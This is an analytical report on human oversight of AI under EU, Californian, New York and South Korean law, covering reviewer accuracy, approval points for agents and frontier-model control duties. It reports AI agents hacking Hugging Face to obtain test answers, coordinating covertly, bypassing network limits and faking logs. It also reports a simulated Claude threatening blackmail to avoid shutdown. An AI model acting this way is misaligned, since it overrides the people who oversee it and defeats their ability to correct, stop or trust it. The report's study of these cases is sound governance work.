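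Organisations can also send reviewers fewer, harder cases. Suppose the software can identify 1,000 uncertain decisions that contain 300 of the 500 errors. A reviewer with the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment would correct about 61 of those errors and introduce about 51. Total errors would fall slightly, instead of more than doubling as they did when the same person reviewed every decision, and the review would take a tenth of the time. However, nobody would check the decisions containing the other 200 errors, and many systems are poor at identifying which decisions they are likely to get wrong.

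### Testing the overseers

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That agreement rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would agree with the machine 95% of the time and leave no errors. Someone who overturned 5% of the outputs at random would agree just as often but leave 950 errors.

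A better test uses cases to which the tester knows the answer. Airport security software already inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. An employer could mix applications with deliberately wrong software assessments among correctly assessed ones, then measure how often reviewers correct the wrong assessments and how often they overturn the right ones. It could also test for bias with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the method is harder to use where experts disagree about the right answer.

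The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, helps define what such a test should measure. The least demanding goal is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding goal is synergy, in which the person corrects errors and leaves good outputs unchanged, well enough that the team outperforms either the person or the machine alone. A test that contains only planted errors would miss the harm done by a reviewer who catches most mistakes but also spoils many correct outputs.

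The framework is a proposal for organising oversight and does not show that organisations which adopt it make fewer mistakes. The EDPS says that regulators still need standard measures of oversight performance. It endorses the legal scholar Johann Laux's idea of publishing test results.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues recount, he found that the policies assumed, without good evidence, that people could oversee algorithms effectively, and he warned that they created "a loophole" through which agencies could adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

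This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, because it chooses the system and controls the data needed to test it. But a fair test would compare the official and machine together with officials who decide without software, who also make mistakes and don't have to prove their accuracy first. A flawed combination may still be better than what it replaces. Requiring full public approval for every minor tool also seems excessive, but any agency that handles thousands of cases a year could afford a trial with planted errors.

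### Reasons to keep human review anyway

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in its idea of fairness. A person who loses a benefit may reasonably want to speak to someone who can understand what the loss means and answer for the decision. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which a form may not capture.

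In the calculation, if a reviewer corrects 20% of wrong outputs and overturns 1% of right ones, accuracy hardly changes, and dignity is a good enough reason to keep the review. If the same reviewer overturns 5% of right outputs, 375 more people receive a wrong decision than without review, and their dignity matters too. The argument from accountability also fails if the reviewer has no real power, because the review then gives the organisation someone to blame without helping the applicant.

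Reviewing decisions only when someone contests them avoids much of this conflict. People who contest a decision are probably more likely than average to have suffered an error, so reviewers see more mistakes and have fewer correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Those people can also supply facts the machine lacked. But it does little for people who don't know the decision was automated, or who lack the time and confidence to object.

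## Can oversight duties be met when AI agents act on their own?

Organisations can probably meet the EU's oversight duty for many AI agents, but only if they limit in advance what an agent may do and require approval before its most consequential actions. People cannot check every step when an agent takes thousands an hour, and stopping an agent after it has taken an irreversible action is too late. The duty also covers only some agents, because it depends on what an agent is used for, not on how independently it acts.

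### From one output to thousands of actions

A CV-scoring tool ranks applicants, and a recruiter handles the remaining steps. An agent could read the applications, write to applicants, book interviews and send rejections. Many of these steps affect people before anyone reviews the agent's work, and later steps build on earlier ones. If the agent misreads an employment date early on, the rejection it later sends may still look reasonable.

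Some failures are visible only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is defensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week it disproportionately turns away students who need supervision, since they tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she could not detect it from any single refusal.

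Agents' abilities are also uneven. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Both experiments date from 2025 and models have improved since, but a good result in one workplace may still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in another.

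### Which agents the duty covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission has confirmed that the Act's existing definitions cover them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky worried that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. This worry seems overstated, because the definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

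The more serious gap is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act classifies systems mainly by intended use. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents and may be subject to few duties under the Act. If its owner connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, its classification can change. The vending agent and the research leader's agent would normally fall outside Article 14. So would an agent that can delete a company's customer database, if its purpose is not on the high-risk list.

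General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have so many possible uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address this problem but do not bind the courts. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises an agent as a recruiter can't avoid the oversight duty by prohibiting recruitment in its terms of service.

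The draft also blocks two other ways to avoid high-risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement has no effect on the classification, the opposite of South Korea's approach. Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, reads the draft as treating several agents working towards one high-risk decision as a single high-risk system.

Some cases remain borderline. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains employees on the job belongs to the high-risk category for vocational training. They also cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses, although the Act was still a draft then.

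Agents outside Article 14 are still regulated. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers also have obligations under the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If an agent refuses someone a job without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the agent's risk class. But Article 22 does not cover errors such as deleting the wrong files.

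### Stopping and reversing an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that two traditional safeguards may fail for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but specifying those events in advance will often be impossible for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible after an agent has taken irreversible actions. They conclude that Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

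The argument about triggers is strongest against automatic switches. Article 14, however, requires a stop that a person can use. A recruiter who notices something odd can press a button without having predicted the problem, although noticing it in time is difficult.

The argument about reversal is harder to answer. The recruiter can reopen a wrongly rejected application but can't unsend the letter, and the applicant may have accepted another job. Still, Article 14 requires that people can "disregard, override or reverse" an output and that the system can halt in a safe state. Neither strictly requires restoring the earlier situation, and the safe state could be a new one in which all unsent letters are on hold. If nobody can reverse an action afterwards, a supervisor can override it only before it happens. Article 14 is therefore better read as a reason to build an approval point before irreversible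 actions than as a rule that agents can't satisfy.

An approval point and a stop button both fail if the agent works around them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic simulation in which Claude learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The agents in the 2026 OpenAI incident bypassed network restrictions. A company that builds a recruitment agent on somebody else's model may be unable to rule out such behaviour, because the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough detail for hands-on oversight.

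### How much can one reviewer check?

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can examine one a minute. Checking every action would take 34 reviewers, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

Suppose also that 20 of the 2,000 actions are harmful. The employer has marked certain kinds of action as risky, such as sending a rejection or deleting a file. The agent takes 60 of these an hour, and they include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewer could either check a random sample or approve only the risky actions:

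| | Random sample | Approval of risky actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all actions checked | 3% | 3% |
| Share of risky actions checked | 3% on average | 100% |
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 0.6 of 20 on average | 16 of 20 |
| When the reviewer sees them | Usually afterwards | Before they take effect |

Approval lets the reviewer see far more of the harmful actions with the same effort, but only because the employer marked the right kinds of action for approval. If those kinds included only five of the harmful actions, the reviewer would see only those five.

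The reviewer may also see a harmful action and not stop it. If the reviewer rejected actions at the same rates as people rejected a chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would block about three of the 16 harmful actions and three of the 44 harmless ones. One minute may be enough to read a rejection letter but not to discover that a misread date led to it.

The arrangement is also fragile. If the agent starts taking 100 risky actions an hour, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each. If the reviewer still spends a minute on each, the backlog grows by 40 actions an hour and reaches 320 after eight hours. The employer will be tempted to mark fewer actions as risky.

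Random sampling, by contrast, is useful for catching faults that cause repeated harm. It has only a 3% chance of including any particular action, so it is nearly useless against a single disaster. But if one fault causes 20 harmful actions every hour, the sample has about a 46% chance of including at least one in the first hour and more than a 99% chance over eight hours. An employer that can afford a second reviewer should probably do both.

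### Setting the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts, and develop the idea of anticipatory control from Baum and Laux's earlier paper. The person in charge first writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- the agent's purposes, and which take priority if they conflict
- the actions, tools and data it may use
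- the values and commitments it should consider where the rules give no clear answer
- the conditions under which it must hand control to a person, such as high stakes, uncertainty or a gradual drift across many actions.

The agent works within these limits. The person then inspects what it did, revises the agenda and repeats the cycle. For example, the research leader could add a rule that the agent must ask her before declining a student.

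Developers can train an agent to respect such limits, or build software around it that blocks any action outside them. Blocking is more robust for simple prohibitions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, recommends removing an agent's access to a tool rather than just instructing it not to use the tool.

Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with the abilities in Article 14(4). A record that people can compare with the agenda helps them monitor the agent and interpret its output, while revisable limits and automatic handovers help them override or stop it.

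Article 14's wording gives less support to using advance limits alone. People must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use" and to override them "in any particular situation". Limits set in advance do not let anyone overrule an unforeseen decision, so on their own they would probably fall short. Limits combined with approval points and a working manual stop would probably comply, since Article 14 requires each ability only as far as is proportionate. Baum and colleagues themselves present advance oversight as an addition to live intervention.

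The objection about foreseeable triggers applies here too, because someone must write the handover conditions in advance. IMDA's partial answer is to block by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy, so the employer has to foresee only the actions it wants to allow. This would not have protected the students, since the agent had permission to decline meetings. Preventing that kind of failure requires limits on an agent's total actions as well as on single actions.

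It is also unclear who must write the agenda. Baum and colleagues suggest that Article 26 could require the deployer to write it, while the provider builds the means to enforce it. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" that turns the deployer into a provider. The Commission should settle this, because otherwise a careful employer that writes an agenda could take on more legal duties than a careless one that doesn't.

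Baum and colleagues acknowledge larger weaknesses in their proposal. A written agenda and regular inspections can become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control. Their analysis also assumes that one person is in charge, but most deployers of high-risk systems are organisations. They also think that current agents do not meet the proposal's technical conditions. They conclude that organisations should defer high-risk deployments if advance oversight is necessary and those conditions remain unmet.

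### Official guidance on agents

Singapore has some of the most practical guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and users can add their own thresholds, such as a spending limit. It also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to justify each approval or rejection in writing.

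The framework also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because rare overrides and quick responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would provide stronger evidence.

In the framework, companies describe how approval can work in their own systems. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and this permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, though a later command that looks suspicious needs new approval. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total payment, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. The oversight happens mostly in advance, which suits payroll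 because the company knows roughly what a normal month looks like.

China issued a policy document on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it jointly. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document calls for clear boundaries between decisions only users may make, decisions that need their authorisation and decisions an agent may make by itself. Users must keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" over an agent's autonomous actions.

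Taken literally, this is broader than Article 14, which covers only high-risk uses. But the document doesn't specify which decisions belong in which group, or how a user could exercise final authority over an action the agent has already completed. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies more on self-assessment and industry rules.

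Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts think people can control agents by setting hard limits on computing power, credit and access, and by shutting systems down. These measures are sensible, but the OpenAI incident shows that limits protect people only if agents can't get around them.

### Records that can prove a person could intervene

An employer may also have to prove that its oversight was real. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that ordinary logs often lack the information a court or regulator would need. A log may record that the agent sent a rejection at 10:42 and had permission to do so, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to prevent it.

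Under Janssen's criterion, a record can support such a finding only if it identifies what an event was in legal terms and how it relates to other events. For example, one agent in a bank may read confidential files about a takeover, and another may send a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted. A breach occurs only if the message contained information from the files, and two separate log entries can't establish that. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help, because the log never recorded whether the two actions were connected.

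The argument is close to true by definition, since a record can't prove a fact that depends on information it lacks. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain the necessary details. He plans to test it by giving three expert panels different kinds of record about the same cases, but has not reported results. The criterion is still useful as a checklist, because the Act's logging duty does not expressly require these details.

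Article 14 requires that people can intervene, so good records alone would not satisfy it. A perfect record of an agent that nobody could stop would only prove the breach. Janssen likewise treats records as evidence of oversight, not as a way to fulfil the duty. For each risky action, the recruitment agent's log should therefore show who could block it, when the request reached that person and when the action took effect. If the reviewer received the request two seconds before the letter went out, the employer would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective.

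## What must developers of the most capable models do to keep them under control?

Developers of frontier models must assess the risk of losing control of them, set out how they will manage that risk, and report some serious incidents. The EU, California and South Korea don't expressly require developers to be able to shut a model down. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required this in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, state officials concluded that the law California adopted instead did not require a report.

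### The shutdown duty that California rejected

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The text that lawmakers passed in August 2024, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting training. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control.

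The developer also had to write a protocol describing when it would shut the model down, and make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees followed the protocol. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a power company, for example, might depend on the model by then.

The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

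According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta, which let anyone download its models, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and relied on standards that did not exist. The shutdown duty was narrower than Meta's objection suggests, because it did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. Meta had a better argument against the ban on unreasonable risk. That ban also took account of what other people might do with modified copies, and a developer can't promise much about a model that anyone can alter.

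In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". But the danger from smaller models is a reason to cover them as well, not to exempt the largest. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations.

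Critics also feared that the threshold would become obsolete (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill would have let a state agency change the computing figure from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost would have changed only with inflation, so a cheaper model with the same abilities would have stayed outside the law.

The disagreement was mostly about when to require precautions. Eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Supporters thought precautions against a catastrophe had to be in place before anyone could prove that one was likely. The shutdown capability would probably have been easy to provide, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off. Committing in writing to the conditions for a shutdown would have been harder.

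### How disclosure replaced the kill switch

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for lawmakers without endorsing any bill. Its approach became known as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

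California adopted this approach in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It was the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The version the governor signed that December is much closer to California's law.

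*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine involve writing a safety framework, publishing it in some form, and assessing and mitigating risks. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include a kill switch. CSIS observes that the most demanding bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. The idea of a kill switch has not disappeared entirely, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

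### The EU's threshold and Article 55

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it (METR, 2026). This deals with Newsom's objection better than SB 53 does, because a small but dangerous model can still come under the rules.

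Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article does not mention shutdown or human oversight. A recital mentions unintended problems of control, but the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

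### What the Code of Practice adds

The chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description is close to the UN panel's definition and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

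A signatory writes a framework for assessing and managing these risks, shares it with the AI Office, and then tests each model. METR reports that outside evaluators should normally examine a new frontier model too, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. Evaluators should have enough information, staff and computing power, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. Where security allows, they may also need a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed.

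The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has defined in advance. These are usually levels of capability or risk that the model must not reach, with a margin for error. For example, the company might decide not to release a model that can disable its own monitoring in a realistic test. Under the Code, the company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before releasing the model in the EU, it must explain that judgement in a report to the AI Office.

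This rule comes closest to a duty to stop of all the frontier-model rules discussed here. It is also more useful than a shutdown capability alone, because it ties stopping to a test result. Its weakness is that the company both writes and applies the criteria. A developer under commercial pressure could set the unacceptable level just above what its next model can do, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to object.

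The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the owner of a risk manages it, others help and monitor, assurance providers check whether the management works, and overseers supervise the whole arrangement. The people responsible must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. The Code does not expressly give any of them the authority to halt a training run on their own.

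Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must identify the root cause.

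OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the AI Office some other adequate way of complying with Article 55. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

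A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and, for each new frontier model, a report summarising its risk assessments. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill says that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. The law doesn't set a safety standard that the explanation must meet, but a developer must keep the commitments in its framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

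This gives companies a reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 allows a company to drop a commitment from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and justifies the change.

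According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), California's law lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk. The evasion counts only if it threatens to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The same threshold applies to a separate category covering models that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

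SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model could get round the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statutory text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page requires these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The word "any" is a weakness, because a company that did few assessments would have little to summarise.

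Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident has proved much more important than the deadline.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR describes its thresholds and risks as the same as SB 53's, but the act requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS reports that an earlier version also required outside evaluation, but that this requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text.

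Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027, resembles California's law but adds a compulsory audit. From January 2028, an independent auditor must check each large developer every year. METR points out that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework, and does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act sets rules for very large models, separate from the duties for high-impact systems. The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds further criteria. Companies whose models exceed it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry.

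Article 32 does not mention loss of control or set a deadline in days for reporting incidents. It covers a system's whole life, which should include testing. But the Act's definitions depend on whether a business "provides" AI, so a company could dispute whether the duties cover a model it never offers to anyone.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
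| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Training computation | 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, plus other criteria |
| Minimum revenue | None | $500 million for most duties | Same as California | None in Article 32 |
| Loss or evasion of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades control and could contribute to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | No separate definition |
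| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No fixed number of days in the Act |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered before release if meant for the EU market, but purely internal models are probably outside | Framework and regular summaries | Same as California | Unclear |

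Suppose a company discovers on 1 March 2027 that a model has escaped its control and caused a serious cybersecurity breach in which someone was injured. If nobody was in further danger, New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March, the EU by 6 March and California by 16 March. Without the injury, the American laws might not require a report.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

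This gap became important during the incident of May to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to get the answers to a test. No person directed the individual steps.

The number of agents and actions made supervision difficult. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions from 9 to 13 July.

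*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Hugging Face itself detected and shut down the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

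Meta then also disclosed an incident, and Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September. The incident involved a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed this. Researchers had long warned that this combination could lead to loss of control, according to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio.

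The panel offered two explanations for the failure, which call for different remedies. The simpler one, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are improving more slowly than models. If so, better isolation would prevent much of the problem. The more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. In that case, a stronger barrier may work only until an agent can plan around it.

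The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to watch its internal agents.

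### Which laws applied to the incident?

At a hearing of the California legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury the least serious harm that counts (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026), and the incident injured nobody.

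The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer. It has three conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack an outsider.

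They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody had yet published evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, has since found that agents faked parts of their activity logs, and the UN panel also says the agents tried to conceal their cheating. Snow spoke before either finding was published. The first two conditions now look easier to satisfy than they did at the hearing.

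The third is still the main obstacle. The financial damage was limited, and an attack on one technology company is far less serious than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Agents that can organise and conceal an attack arguably demonstrate a higher risk of a much worse one, but a company should not need to settle that question before deciding whether it has to file a report. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint more generally, since officials need reports to find out whether an incident was dangerous. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

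OpenAI may still have had other duties under SB 53, which requires the company to follow its published framework. In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss-of-control risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerned new models, not the incident itself. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack.

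The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had not taken effect. They would not have changed the result, because a 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to an incident that falls outside the definition.

The EU rules probably required more. OpenAI had signed the Code, and a break-in at another company's systems plausibly counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach", which signatories must report within five days. One of the two models involved was already available to the public, so the Act's exclusion of models still in development would not cover it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a modified version, with safeguards switched off, that it had never released. It could also point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on physical harm, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August.

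In South Korea, Article 32 would have required OpenAI to have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents if its models met the decree's criteria. It is doubtful that this requirement extends to an internal test in another country.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm through a critical failure of controls, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or certain other causes. The definition required neither injury nor deception, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether that risk had demonstrably increased.

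It is less clear that the shutdown duty would have helped, because OpenAI's engineers did not recognise the problem when they first saw signs of it and so had no reason to use a kill switch. The bill's yearly audits and written conditions for a shutdown might have done more if they had made the unexplained traffic in May a reason to stop.

### Are the rules too weak?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying. She also said it was well known that no company had met the threshold for incident reports when the law passed.

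After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The public learned as much as it did about the incident largely because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish and OpenAI let investigators in. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

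Arnold and Llerena want the laws to require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They also want governments to know much more about models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. To limit the burden on companies, they would let them report most such events periodically and in confidence. This seems right, because a short confidential report takes little work compared with the risk of missing a warning like the one in May.

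*The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies a larger gap that reporting alone would leave. State AI statutes require reports, assessments and disclosure, but give no one the power to halt an AI agent. Even an official who received a perfect report on the first day could only ask questions and perhaps alert the victim, because SB 53 gives officials no authority to order OpenAI to stop its tests.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also think that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026) calls for stronger testing and human oversight of AI that is highly autonomous or whose use is hard to reverse, while allowing lower-risk uses to proceed more quickly.

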